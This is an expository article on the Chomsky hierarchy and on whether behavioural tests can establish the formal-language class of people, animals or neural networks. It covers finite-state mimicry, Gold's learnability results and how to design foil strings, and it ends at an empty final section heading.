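# Inferring a system's formal-language class from its behaviour, and the use of the Chomsky hierarchy to test neural networks

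## Formal languages, automata and what a behavioural test observes

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies patterns in strings of symbols into four levels, ranked by how much memory, and what kind, a machine needs to tell whether a string fits the pattern. The linguist Noam Chomsky developed it in the 1950s while asking what sort of grammar could describe English. Psychologists now use it to compare pattern learning in people and other animals, and machine-learning researchers use it to test neural networks.

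In most of these tests, an experimenter picks a pattern from a known level of the Chomsky hierarchy, exposes a subject to examples, and then presents new strings to see which ones the subject treats as fitting the pattern. A subject that sorts the new strings correctly seems to have the computing power that the level requires. Researchers disagree about how good that inference is, and some of the disagreement is about what the question means.

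### Strings, languages and grammars

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a language is any finite or infinite set of strings. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) uses these definitions, which differ little from those in Chomsky's (1956) *Three Models for the Description of Language*. The definitions do not involve meaning. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) gives the example of a grammar that accepts "cat" and rejects "katze" but contains nothing about felines.

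A finite language can be written out as a list, but an infinite one needs a finite description. A grammar describes a language with a set of rules for rewriting strings. For example, a grammar might have the two rules S → aSb and S → ab, where S is a placeholder that must be replaced before the string is finished. Starting from S, using the first rule twice gives aSb and then aaSbb, and using the second rule gives aaabbb. These rules generate ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on without limit. This language is written aⁿbⁿ and consists of all strings of one or more a's followed by the same number of b's.

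A recogniser works in the opposite direction, taking a finished string and accepting or rejecting it. It recognises a language if it accepts all the strings in that language and no others. For example, a device that accepts every string of a's and b's accepts all of aⁿbⁿ, but it doesn't recognise aⁿbⁿ because it also accepts strings outside that language. It recognises the set of all strings of a's and b's, which is one of the simplest languages.

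### The four classes and their machines

In *On certain formal properties of grammars*, Chomsky (1959) obtained the hierarchy by placing increasingly tight restrictions on the form of a grammar's rules. Each type of grammar turned out to match a type of abstract machine. All the machines have a fixed, finite set of internal states, but they differ in the memory they have beyond those states.

| Class | What a rule may do | Machine | Memory beyond its states | Example |
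|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Replace a placeholder with one letter, or one letter and one placeholder | Finite-state automaton | None | (ab)ⁿ: ab, abab, ababab |
| Context-free | Replace a placeholder with any string | Pushdown automaton | Unbounded stack, top item only | aⁿbⁿ; mirror strings such as abba |
| Context-sensitive | Replace a placeholder with any string, but only between stated neighbours | Linear bounded automaton | Tape limited by the length of the input | Copied strings such as abbabb |
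| Recursively enumerable | Replace any string with any other | Turing machine | Unbounded tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

The finite-state automaton is the most important one to understand, because everything later depends on its limits. Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, define it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and incoming symbol, and a subset of accepting states. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends. For (ab)ⁿ, three working states are enough: nothing read yet, just read an a, and just read a b. Only the last is an accepting state. The automaton rejects any string that starts with b or has the same letter twice in a row. Some English phrases have a similar pattern. *One model for the learning of language*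 gives the example "Bring me two boats, three accordions, and six babies", where each number word needs its noun before the next pair begins.

Fitch and Friederici stress that finite-state automata can enforce a match between the first and last symbols of a string across any distance, as in an a, then any number of b's, then another a. The automaton needs only one state to record that the string began with an a, regardless of how many b's follow.

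A pushdown automaton adds a stack, a store in which the last item put on is the first to come off. To recognise aⁿbⁿ, the machine puts a token on the stack for every a, removes one for every b, and accepts if the tokens and the b's run out together. To recognise mirror strings, which consist of a string followed by its own reversal, it stores the first half symbol by symbol and then checks the second half against the stored symbols as they come off in reverse order. Nothing in the string marks the middle, so this machine must be nondeterministic, meaning that it may have several possible next moves and accepts if any sequence of them succeeds. In *Context-Free Grammars and Pushdown Storage*, which reports joint work with Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, Chomsky (1962) proved that pushdown automata accept exactly the context-free languages.

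Copied strings sit a level higher in the hierarchy than mirror strings, which people tend to find odd because they look no harder. To check the second half of the copied string abbabb, a pushdown automaton first needs the first symbol it stored, which is at the bottom of its stack. Hunter (2020), in *The Chomsky Hierarchy*, makes the same point in terms of grammars. A context-free grammar builds the mirror string abaaba by wrapping a pair of a's around baab, itself a mirror string, and no such wrapping produces copies. A linear bounded automaton can recognise copies because it can move back and forth along a tape that holds the whole input, ticking off matching symbols.

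At the top of the hierarchy, the standard example is the set of strings that describe a Turing machine that eventually halts. A recogniser can simulate the described machine and accept if the simulation stops, but if it never stops, the recogniser never gives an answer. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no machine can decide in every case whether the described machine halts. Behavioural testing cannot reach this level in practice because a tester cannot wait forever. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) limited their large set of experiments to tasks that finish in finite time.

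### Why no finite-state automaton recognises aⁿbⁿ

To prove this, suppose an automaton with k states is given each run of a's in turn, from a single a up to k + 1 a's. There are more runs than states, so at least two runs must leave the automaton in the same state. In Hunter's example, these are runs of 73 and 94. The state does not record which of the two runs was read, so if 73 b's follow, the automaton passes through the same states in both cases and gives the same answer. But 73 a's followed by 73 b's belongs to the language and 94 a's followed by 73 b's does not, so the answer is wrong for one of them.

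Adding states postpones the collision but cannot prevent it. Allowing the automaton several possible next states does not help either, because it can then be described by the set of states it could be in, and a finite set of states has only finitely many subsets. Rabin and Scott also found that an automaton that can move back over the input and reread it still recognises only regular languages.

The idea behind the proof also gives a measure of difficulty. Two openings of a string can share a state only if exactly the same continuations are acceptable after both. Rabin and Scott, crediting Anil Nerode, showed that when openings are grouped by this test, the number of groups equals the smallest number of states needed to recognise the language. For aⁿbⁿ the number is infinite, but each extra a adds only one more opening to keep apart. The number grows much faster for mirror strings, because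 a two-letter alphabet allows 2ᵐ first halves of length m, each with its own required second half. Chomsky's 1956 paper accordingly puts the number of states needed at 2ᵐ or more.

The proof concerns the entire infinite set and requires n to be unbounded. If n is capped, whether at a hundred or a billion, the result no longer holds.

### What mastery of one pattern implies

Each class contains the one below it, so every regular language is also context-free, and every context-free language is also context-sensitive (leaving aside a technicality about the empty string). Hunter adds that each class also includes languages the one below lacks. Fitch and Friederici call everything beyond the finite-state level supra-regular. Because the classes nest, a subject that actually recognises aⁿbⁿ has more than finite-state power, but it might have a stack, a tape or something else. In *The Use of Formal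 Language Theory in Studies of Artificial Language Learning*, Rogers and Hauser therefore describe a successful experiment as showing a capacity for patterns of "at least this level of complexity". This lower bound holds only if the subject has learned the intended pattern.

It is easy to read too much into the bound. A class contains languages of wildly different difficulty, and success with one says little about the rest. Fitch and Friederici's example is the Manhattan phone book. As a finite list it is a regular language, at the lowest level of the hierarchy, and no human being could master it. So a monkey that learns (ab)ⁿ has not shown that it can learn regular languages in general, and neither has a person. (Researchers have also worked out finer divisions inside the regular class.)

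The same caution applies higher in the hierarchy, as counter machines show. A counter machine is a finite-state automaton with one or more unbounded counters. One counter is enough to recognise aⁿbⁿ, by adding one for each a and subtracting one for each b. Two counters are enough for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, a context-sensitive language that no pushdown automaton can recognise. Yet Chomsky observed in a 1962 paper that a store used only as a counter cannot handle mirror strings, which are only context-free. With a two-letter alphabet, there are over a million possible first halves to distinguish after twenty symbols, while a counter that starts at zero and moves by at most one per symbol has at most 21 values. Each further symbol doubles the number of halves but gives the counter only one more value. A system with this kind of memory could therefore pass a test based on a context-sensitive language and fail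 one based on a context-free language.

### Three meanings of one question

"Which class does this system's computation belong to?" can be a question about the set of strings the system accepts, the languages its architecture could recognise under some setting of its adjustable parts, or the memory the system actually uses when it does the task. People switch between these three questions, which can have different answers.

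A pushdown automaton can be programmed to accept (ab)ⁿ by pushing a token onto its stack at each a and popping it at each b. The language it accepts is regular, although pushdown automata can accept any context-free language. It uses a stack as memory, but the stack never holds more than one token, so an extra state would work just as well.

If the question is about the set of strings a system accepts, then read strictly it has a trivial answer for anything physical, because finite memory makes that set regular. Stabler (2012), in *Patterns and factors in natural systems*, asks when a physical computer uses a non-regular language, and quotes a standard textbook's remark that the computer can be viewed as a finite-state machine. Anyone who says that a laptop or a brain recognises aⁿbⁿ must be describing how it would behave with more memory. Fitch and Friederici defend this practice. They argue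 that a pushdown automaton with a stack of limited depth may still be the better model of a person, because it fails where people do, on deeply embedded sentences.

The formal-language class of a neural network architecture depends on how much computation and numerical precision one assumes. Delétang and colleagues review proofs that recurrent neural networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal state, are as powerful as Turing machines if they have unlimited computing steps and arbitrarily precise numbers. Later analyses that limit both more tightly place simple recurrent networks at the regular level. Butoi and colleagues note that the formal results usually do not address the gap between what a network could do with some setting of its parameters and what training finds.

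The memory a system uses is the hardest of the three to infer from its behaviour. Rogers and Hauser point out that a single counter can recognise aⁿbⁿ without recursion, although the usual grammar for the language is recursive. In their view, success on a pattern supports only conclusions that hold for every mechanism able to produce it. That seems right, and it rules out many of the claims people would like to make about the mind using a stack.

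### What the tester has to go on

Rabin and Scott introduce the automaton as a black box with a typewriter keyboard. Someone types a string, presses a button to mark the end, and a light shows "yes" or "no". A behavioural tester is in roughly this position but has no light, and so has to decide what counts as a "yes". In the animal experiments that Rogers and Hauser discuss, subjects first hear strings that follow a pattern, and the experimenter then looks for signs of surprise, such as greater attention, at strings that depart from it. Butoi and colleagues train networks that output a number between 0 and 1, and they count one half or more as acceptance.

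Delétang and colleagues gave their networks transduction tasks, in which the network turns an input string into an output string instead of accepting or rejecting it. They did this because there is no general recipe for a finite set of wrong strings good enough to train a recogniser. But the change of task changes what the levels of the hierarchy mean. When the task is to reverse a string of a's and b's, the possible inputs form a regular language and so do the possible outputs, yet a machine needs a stack to turn each input into its output. Delétang and colleagues say that they are ranking tasks, not languages, and argue that the same kinds of machine apply. Butoi and colleagues object that the Chomsky hierarchy is defined for recognisers, and that results on transduction bear on a parallel hierarchy of functions that theorists understand less well. They are correct about the definitions,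 so a network's score at reversing strings is evidence about its memory but does not place the network on Chomsky's scale without a further argument.

Recognition tests can also mislead if the strings are poorly chosen. Suppose a subject has seen only aaabbb. Rogers and Hauser list several languages that fit: strings in which the a's come before the b's, the even-length strings among these, strings with equal numbers of each letter in any order, and aⁿbⁿ with n no greater than three. To separate the first three from aⁿbⁿ, the tester needs foils, which are strings that break the intended rule but satisfy a simpler one. A subject that checks only the order of the letters will wrongly accept aabbb. One that also checks for even length will reject it, because it has five letters, so the tester needs a foil such as aabbbb. To catch a subject that stops at three, the tester has to present a longer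 correct string, such as aaaabbbb.

Random wrong strings are nearly useless for testing whether a system has learned a language such as aⁿbⁿ. Of the 1,024 strings of ten a's and b's, only aaaaabbbbb belongs to the language. A system that checks only whether the a's come before the b's, which takes a handful of states, will wrongly accept ten of the other 1,023 and so score about 99 per cent on them. Butoi and colleagues therefore draw half of their candidate wrong strings at random and make the other half by applying small random edits to correct strings, so that many of these are near misses.

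However well the tester chooses inputs, the experiment produces only a finite list of strings and the response to each. Chomsky remarked in 1956 that a list is a trivial finite-state grammar, so some finite-state automaton can always reproduce all the responses.

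## The argument that finite behaviour never fixes the class

Every finite list of responses can be reproduced by some finite-state automaton, so a sceptic can conclude that no behavioural test shows that a system has more than finite-state power. The logic is sound. A finite record doesn't rule out any of the higher levels either, so it can't fix the system's class at all.

### Why a finite record fits every class

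We can turn a list of answers into an automaton with one state for each prefix of the strings on the list. If the list consists of abb and aba, the prefixes are the empty string, a, ab, abb and aba. Each letter takes the automaton to the next longer prefix if there is one, and otherwise to a dead state, which rejects everything from then on. A state is accepting if its prefix is a string the subject accepted. The automaton needs at most one state for each letter on the list, plus two. For a thousand strings of a thousand letters each, that is about a million states, which any phone could store.

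The stronger conclusion holds because changing a language on finitely many strings never changes its class. We can combine a machine for the original language, whether it has a stack, a tape or no extra memory, with the automaton for the list of changes. The combined machine gives the list's answer for strings on the list and the original machine's answer for all others. It has more states than the original but no new kind of memory, so the altered language is no higher in the hierarchy. It can't be lower either, because undoing the changes is also a finite change, so if the altered language were in a lower class, the original would be in that class too.

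A tester can therefore overestimate or underestimate the class. Any language can be changed to match a finite record of answers without changing its class. A perfect score on aⁿbⁿ up to a thousand letters is consistent with a regular language that contains no longer strings. A perfect score on (ab)ⁿ up to the same length is consistent with a language whose longer strings are the mirror strings, and no finite-state automaton recognises that language. Failure is no more conclusive. A subject that rejects every string of aⁿbⁿ up to a thousand letters might accept all the longer ones and nothing else, which would make its language non-regular. Nobody expects animals or networks to behave like this, but that expectation comes from a preference for simple explanations, not from the record.

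### What mimicry costs

A finite-state mimic always exists, but its size depends on the pattern. Under Rabin and Scott's rule, two openings can share a state only if the same continuations are acceptable after both. This gives an exact count for aⁿbⁿ with n capped at N. The automaton needs N + 1 states to count the a's, from zero to N. Once the b's begin, it only has to track how many are still to come, from N − 1 down to zero, which takes another N states. A dead state for strings that have already gone wrong brings the total to 2N + 2. With N = 500, an automaton with 1,002 states gives the right answer on every string of up to 1,000 letters, including every possible foil.

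Mirror strings need far more states, because Chomsky's minimum for halves of m letters is 2ᵐ, which doubles with each letter added to the half.

| Longest string | States for aⁿbⁿ | States for mirror strings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 letters | 22 | At least 1,024 |
| 40 letters | 42 | At least 1,048,576 |
| 1,000 letters | 1,002 | At least 2⁵⁰⁰, a number with 151 digits |

The earlier figure of a million states for any thousand strings of a thousand letters is smaller because whoever builds the list automaton already knows which strings the tester chose. A subject doesn't know this in advance, so it has to be ready for any string the tester might choose. A tester might reasonably say that a subject with 2⁵⁰⁰ states is not a serious possibility, and that good results on long mirror strings therefore point to something other than a finite-state automaton.

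But the figure of 2⁵⁰⁰ is for a device that never makes a mistake, and a device that makes a few can be much smaller. Suppose all the test strings have 1,000 letters. If a stands for 0 and b for 1, the first half of a mirror string spells out a binary number, and the second half spells out the same number backwards. The device can store only the number's remainder on division by 997. Finite-state automata can compute remainders. *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (Akhlaghpour, 2020) gives the example of division by 7, where they can find the remainder for numbers of any length. As the device reads the second half, it subtracts what each letter contributes, and it accepts the string if the final remainder is zero. Keeping track of the remainder and the position in the string takes just under a million states. This device accepts every mirror string of 1,000 letters, rejects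 every string that has a single letter wrong, and wrongly accepts about one random foil in a thousand. A test with a few hundred foils could easily miss the fault.

Real systems also have a lot of states. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. A hidden state of 256 numbers with 32 bits each has 8,192 bits and so up to 2⁸¹⁹² settings. The network is strictly a finite-state automaton, but knowing this is almost no help in predicting how it will do on a test. Going by the count alone, it has enough states to check mirror strings with halves of 8,000 letters, and to count the a's in aⁿbⁿ far beyond any length a tester could present. It may not be able to use its settings that way, because the arithmetic that updates the numbers limits which setting can follow which. But a shortage of states would not explain a failure on strings of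 a hundred letters.

### Experiments on a machine of unknown size

Knowing that the system is a finite-state automaton doesn't help the tester much. In 1956, Edward Moore became the first to study what experiments can reveal about the inside of such machines. He imagined an experimenter who feeds in symbols and sees an output after each one. He proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would have given the same outputs, although some longer experiment would tell the two apart.

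The second machine is the original with an added counter that stops at k + 1, where k is the length of the longest run of symbols in the experiment. It gives the same outputs as the original until the counter stops, and different outputs afterwards. If the original has s states, the new machine needs at most s(k + 2). The experimenter can rule it out with a longer run, but a machine with a larger counter would fit that run too.

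Knowing a limit on the number of states removes this difficulty. Kornai, in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, cites Moore for the result that an experimenter with this knowledge can reconstruct the automaton with a finite number of queries. Without a known limit, the experimenter can never safely stop querying.

Even a complete record of a machine's responses to every possible input would not determine its internal structure. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives an example of two ten-state automata that behave in the same way but have different connections between their states. For each state of one, the other has a state from which it gives the same outputs for every input, but no matching of the states also preserves the connections. The complete behaviour does determine the smallest automaton that could produce it. Merging all the states that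 no input can tell apart produces this automaton, which Calude and colleagues prove is unique except for the names of its states.

Moore found another obstacle, which matters more for animals than for networks. For some machines, an experimenter with only one copy can't work out which state it started in, even with a complete description of the machine. An input that would separate one pair of possible starting states sends another pair to the same state, and after that nothing can separate them. A tester can return a trained network to its starting state before every string, but an animal remembers earlier trials, so it may be in a slightly different state each time.

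### Learning that never ends

Moore's theorem is about experiments that stop. In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve if the examples kept coming forever. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes the model. At each step the learner receives one example and guesses the language, and it may revise that guess later. It succeeds if, from some step on, it always makes the same correct guess. Gold called this identification in the limit. He was partly interested in how children learn to speak, but his definitions also fit a tester trying to identify a subject's language from its behaviour.

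Any single language can be learned in this sense by a learner that always guesses that language, so the interesting question is whether one learner can succeed on every language in a class. Gold considered two kinds of evidence. A text presents only strings in the language, in any order and with any number of repeats, but every string in the language must eventually appear. An informant presents every possible string, labelled as belonging to the language or not. Someone who records a bird's songs collects something like a text, while someone who presents strings to a subject and notes whether it accepts them is using the subject as an informant.

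No learner can identify every language in a class from a text if the class contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. This applies to all four levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, since even the smallest, the class of regular languages, contains every finite language. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a simple proof that needs only an infinite sequence of languages, each strictly containing the one before, and their union. For example, the versions of aⁿbⁿ with n capped at 1, 2, 3 and so on form such a sequence, and their union is aⁿbⁿ.

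For any learner, the proof constructs a text on which that learner fails. The text repeats ab until the learner guesses that n is capped at one. It then adds aabb and repeats the two strings until the learner guesses a cap of two, then adds aaabbb, and so on. If the learner never makes the required guess at some stage, it has failed to learn that capped language. If it makes the required guess at every stage, it changes its guess infinitely often on a text for the uncapped language, so it has failed to learn that one. The same construction works against an observer who only wants to know whether there is a cap. Every capped version is regular and the uncapped one is not, so this observer is trying to determine the language's class.

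Johnson stresses that the difficulty comes from how the candidate languages relate to one another, not from how complex each one is. If no two candidates share a string, a single example identifies the right one, however complex they are. Dana Angluin later found the exact condition for learning from a text. Each candidate language must have a finite sample that does not fit any smaller candidate contained in it. The language aⁿbⁿ fails this condition because every finite sample of it also fits some cap on n. But if the only candidates are (ab)ⁿ and aⁿbⁿ, the string aabb identifies the language as aⁿbⁿ. What a finite test can show therefore depends heavily on which alternatives the tester considers.

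Labelled examples are much more powerful. With an informant, Gold showed, a learner can identify every primitive recursive language, meaning roughly every language that a program can decide with loops whose number of repetitions is known before each loop begins. These include all the context-sensitive languages, and so everything in the lower classes. The learner can work through a fixed list of candidates, always guessing the first one that agrees with all the examples so far. If the right language is fiftieth on the list, every different language above it disagrees with it about some string. The informant presents all the strings eventually, so the wrong candidates drop out and the learner settles on the right one for good. (The method does not extend to all the languages that a program can decide.)

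This is consistent with the earlier result that a finite record never fixes the class, because the learner cannot detect when it has settled. At every step it has seen only finitely many examples, other languages fit them just as well, and the next string might prove its guess wrong. There is also no deadline by which it must be right. The uncapped language aⁿbⁿ and the version capped at N agree on every string of up to 2N + 1 letters, so a learner that had to decide by a fixed length would get one of them wrong for large enough N. The lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* compare the learner's position with that of scientists, who change a hypothesis when an observation contradicts it but never get confirmation that the current one is right.

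A tester who has found a grammar that perfectly describes the subject's behaviour may still not know the class of the language, because no algorithm can decide, for every context-free grammar, whether its language is regular. Placing the language in the hierarchy may take a separate proof.

Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help identify the class either. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (2021) extends Gold's theorem to different ways of measuring the distance between languages. It gives a simple measure under which a class of the kind Gold ruled out becomes learnable, but adds that such measures are irrelevant to models of how people acquire language. Two languages can be very close and still belong to different classes. Suppose the distance between them is the probability that they disagree about a string drawn at random from some fixed distribution. Very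 long strings then count for very little in total, so removing all strings above a large enough length changes a language, such as aⁿbⁿ, by as little as anyone likes. The remaining language is finite and therefore regular, so every target language has a regular language within any positive distance of it, however small.

Johnson argues that Gold's results have little bearing on how children learn language, because Gold's standard of success is both too loose and too strict. It sets no time limit, whereas children learn a language within a few years, and it requires success on every possible text, however strange. Johnson compares the results with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what any calculator can do but causes no problems for the calculators people use. The same criticism is fair when applied to testers, because to make an observer fail, someone has to choose each string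 of the text in response to the observer's guesses, which no songbird does. But the learner's inability to know that it is right doesn't depend on a strange text, since it holds for labelled examples in any order.

### Whether physical systems are only finite-state machines

Petersson, Folia and Hagoort (2012), in *What artificial grammar learning reveals about the neurobiology of syntax*, reach the sceptic's conclusion without discussing tests. They argue that the Chomsky hierarchy is irrelevant to brains because brains are finite. Their proof starts with a Turing machine whose tape has a fixed length. The machine has finitely many internal states, positions on the tape and possible tape contents. Treating each combination of the three as a single state gives a finite-state automaton that does everything the Turing machine did. The same argument applies to a pushdown automaton with a stack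 of limited depth. By this reasoning, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory is a finite-state automaton with about 2 to the power of 137 billion states. The argument would still apply to a brain that stored information in continuous quantities, because noise limits how finely it can tell one value from another.

Kornai uses a similar argument to claim that human languages are regular, and estimates how many states an automaton needs to recognise them. Kornai estimates that the relevant part of the brain has at most 10⁸ cells with 100 to 1,000 states each, so an automaton whose number of states is 1 followed by a billion zeros is more than large enough. Kornai also arrives at a far lower limit of 10¹⁶ states, by reasoning that a speaker can complete the opening of any grammatical sentence with at most four more words, and that a language has at most 10,000 classes of interchangeable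 words.

The lower estimate doesn't follow. It assumes that at most 10,000 states can lead into any given state, but vocabulary size only limits how many states a given state can lead to. A counterexample is the language that contains every string of a's and b's followed by a full stop, and also every string aⁿbⁿ without one. One more symbol is enough to complete any string of a's and b's, yet no finite-state automaton recognises this language.

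The larger estimate is harder to dispute, but the appeal to physical limits also counts against the finite-state description. A physical device eventually wears out, so there is a longest string that it will ever read, and a lookup table could contain its answer to every string up to that length. If physical limits settle the question, then brains and laptops are only lookup tables, and they can no more recognise an infinite regular language such as (ab)ⁿ than they can recognise aⁿbⁿ. Petersson and colleagues favour the finite-state description because it is the only one in the hierarchy with both a finite mechanism and a finite memory, but it still allows inputs longer than any physical device could read.

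Akhlaghpour offers a better way to distinguish computing systems, based on whether a system's description limits how much memory it can use. The description is whatever determines which problem the system solves, such as a program or a wiring diagram. A lookup table's description fixes the longest input it can handle. A finite-state automaton can take inputs of any length, but its transition table fixes the amount of memory in advance. A Turing machine's program specifies how to use the tape but not how long the tape is, so the machine can take up more memory as it works.

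By this standard, a laptop running a program that counts a's and b's is different from an automaton with 1,002 states. The program will eventually run out of memory, but if it stores its count in a form that can grow, the same program will count further on a computer with more memory. The automaton can handle more than 500 a's only if someone gives it a new table. A recurrent network with a fixed number of units at fixed precision is like the automaton, because its memory is part of its design and a larger hidden state would make it a different network. Some proofs about the power of neural networks instead store a string in the digits of a single number, but Akhlaghpour concludes that a physical system could store at most a few dozen bits this way.

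The standard's implications for brains are less clear. Akhlaghpour thinks that the usual network models give a brain no way to add memory during a computation, and so proposes that the memory could be in strands of RNA that cells lengthen as they compute. Nobody had found such a system in nature at the time. In *Toward the quantification of cognition*, Granger (2020) separates the machinery that carries out the steps of a computation, which is finite-state in any system, from the operations that the system can perform on its memory. Granger then uses evidence about behaviour and brain anatomy to place human beings at the level of nested-stack automata. These are pushdown automata that can also read inside their stack and create new stacks there, and they are well below Turing machines in computational power.

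Granger disagrees with Petersson and colleagues mainly about whether a memory limit belongs in the description of the brain's mechanism or is only a fact about how much memory happens to be available. Petersson and colleagues accept that the brain might use a stack of limited depth, though they advise against taking such models too seriously. An engineer can add memory to a laptop and see what happens. Nobody can do that with a brain, although giving a person pencil and paper comes close, and Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating. Two devices could give the same answers to every string that anyone will ever present, even though one has a limit built into its table and the other would go further with more memory. To tell them apart, a tester would have to know how they are built.

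## The argument that generalisation to longer strings is good evidence

Experimenters who run these tests know that some finite-state automaton could always have given the same answers. In *Aural Pattern Recognition Experiments and the Subregular Hierarchy*, Rogers and Pullum (2011) write that a tester can never completely rule out that a subject has learned a finite set that happens to contain all the right strings. They think the tester can still be reasonably sure that it has not, if the subject accepts correct strings longer than any it has heard before.

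The argument is an inference to the best explanation, like most inferences in science. A subject hears only aabb and aaabbb, then accepts aaaabbbb and rejects aaabbbb. We would expect these answers if it compares the number of a's with the number of b's, whereas if it has memorised a list, aaaabbbb is on that list only by coincidence.

### Why linguists treat languages as infinite

Chomsky reasoned in a similar way about people. In a passage that Fitch and Friederici quote, he says that a grammar must explain how speakers can produce and understand new sentences, including some much longer than any they have heard. He did not think anyone had observed an infinite language, and he wrote in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) that linguists assume languages are infinite to simplify their description. He added that a grammar without recursive devices, such as rules that can apply to their own output,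 would be "prohibitively complex".

Kornai (2014), in *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy*, describes a grammar that generates sentences by coin tosses. Heads adds "great-" and leads to another toss, while tails adds "grandfather was a true pioneer" and ends the sentence. This grammar has two states and can generate infinitely many sentences. Banning sentences with nine or more "greats" would affect only about one sentence in 500, but the grammar would then need at least ten states to keep count. The ban hardly changes what the language can convey, since the average information per sentence falls only from 2 bits to about 1.98.

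Savitch makes the idea precise in *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite*. He calls a finite language "essentially infinite" if some infinite language has a smaller description and agrees with it on every string up to the length of the finite language's longest string. Up to that length, the two languages must exclude the same strings as well as include the same ones. Otherwise the set of all strings, which is very easy to describe, would count as a good extension of every finite language.

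One of Savitch's examples is the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. An automaton needs two states to recognise this set if the strings can be any length, but at least n + 1 states if it must reject strings of more than n symbols. Savitch proves that every reasonable type of grammar has infinitely many essentially infinite languages. This is because cutting an infinite language off at greater and greater lengths produces infinitely many different finite languages, but only finitely many grammars are as small as the full language's grammar or smaller. From some length onwards, every cut-off version therefore needs a larger grammar than the full language does.

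### Levelt's estimate and the limited stack

Fitch and Friederici also report an argument from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt against finite-state models of English, specifically Markov models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. In their example, a description of a woman's invitation to lecture in New York puts 15 words between "woman" and "seems". An attentive listener would notice if the verb were "seem". A model that uses the previous 15 words, with only four possibilities for each, must cover 4¹⁵ combinations, or just over a billion. Fitch and Friederici say that a child would have to set about 30 parameters per second throughout childhood. That figure is too high, because at that rate the child would finish in about 14 months. Over ten years, the rate would be between three and four per second, which is still implausible.

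More seriously, the estimate applies only to models that remember just the last few words. Fitch and Friederici conclude that no regular grammar can adequately model English, but a finite-state automaton can remember that the subject was singular without remembering the words between it and the verb. Rogers and Pullum discuss the sentence "Which problem did your professor say she thought was unsolvable?", in which "she thought" can be repeated any number of times. To check the agreement, a device only has to record which pairs of neighbouring words have occurred, such as "which problem" and "was unsolvable". This puts the pattern near the bottom of the regular class.

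Nested clauses are harder for finite-state models, because each unfinished clause has a subject whose verb has not yet appeared. If each subject can be singular or plural, a model must distinguish 2ᵈ combinations when d clauses are unfinished. People find these sentences hard too. Rogers and Hauser use the example "people people left left", which means that the people whom other people left also left. With three or more of each word, most people lose track. People find "people who were left by people who were left left" much easier. A finite-state automaton can handle any number of repetitions of its "by" phrase.

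A pushdown automaton whose stack holds only two or three items has the same strengths and weaknesses. An item can stay on the stack for any number of words, so distance doesn't matter, but each additional unfinished clause takes up a place. A Markov model with a 15-word window fails in the opposite way. It could learn "people people people left left left", which is only six words long, but would miss an agreement error across 20 words.

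However, a finite-state automaton with one state for each possible content of the limited stack would make the same mistakes as the pushdown automaton. If the stack holds up to three items of two kinds, there are only 15 possible contents, so the stack doesn't make the description much simpler. With 100 kinds of item there are 1,010,101 possible contents, and the finite-state description has to repeat the rules for a clause at every depth. The case for the stack therefore depends on how much a person has to remember about each unfinished clause. Rogers and Pullum add that an animal with limited memory may still use a strategy that has no built-in limit and fails only when the memory runs out.

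### Choosing the test strings

Rogers and Pullum's rules for designing a test start from the fact that a subject exposed only to correct strings could have learned any set containing them. The tester should first list the sets the subject might plausibly have learned, including ones broader and narrower than the intended set. For each of these, the tester then looks for strings that are in that set or the intended set, but not both. Only these strings can show which of the two the subject has learned.

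Suppose the subject has heard only aaabbb and the intended language is aⁿbⁿ. The table shows how the subject would respond to Rogers and Pullum's four test strings under each of six possible rules.

| What the subject has learned | Finite-state? | aabbbb | aabbb | aaaabbbb | ababab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | No | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| a's before b's | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
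| a's before b's, even length | Yes | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Equal numbers, any order | No | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| aⁿbⁿ with n at most 3 | Yes | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Any string of a's and b's | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Of the three foils, only aabbbb distinguishes a subject that has learned aⁿbⁿ from one that checks only order, or only order and even length. The correct string aaaabbbb detects a subject that has learned the pattern only up to n = 3. Rejecting ababab shows only that the subject has learned neither of the two rules that ignore order. A very simple automaton that checks order would also reject ababab. A subject that compares the numbers of a's and b's but ignores order would accept it, even though no finite-state automaton can apply that rule. Rogers and Pullum conclude that contrasting aⁿbⁿ with (ab)ⁿ, as most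 of these experiments had done, gives no evidence about the finite-state boundary.

The four strings distinguish all six rules, but a tester can rule out only the rivals on the list. Suppose the subject checks that the a's come before the b's and that the numbers of a's and b's leave the same remainder when divided by three. An automaton with eight states can do this, and it gives the same answers as the aⁿbⁿ rule on all four strings. To detect this rule, the tester needs a foil such as aabbbbb, with two a's and five b's.

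Longer correct strings are not enough on their own either. Rogers and Pullum describe a class of regular languages that depend on counting only up to a threshold. A subject might compare the numbers of a's and b's exactly up to ten and treat anything larger as "many". It would accept every correct string, however long, and reject every short foil. A good test of generalisation therefore has to include near misses at the new lengths, such as 20 a's followed by 21 b's, which this subject would wrongly accept.

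Averaging results across subjects can also mislead. Fitch and Friederici credit van Heijningen and colleagues with noticing that a group of birds could seem to have learned aⁿbⁿ when each bird was using a different finite-state rule. They suggest analysing each bird separately, or treating each grammar as a hypothesis and calculating how probable the bird's responses would be under it.

### What success and failure show

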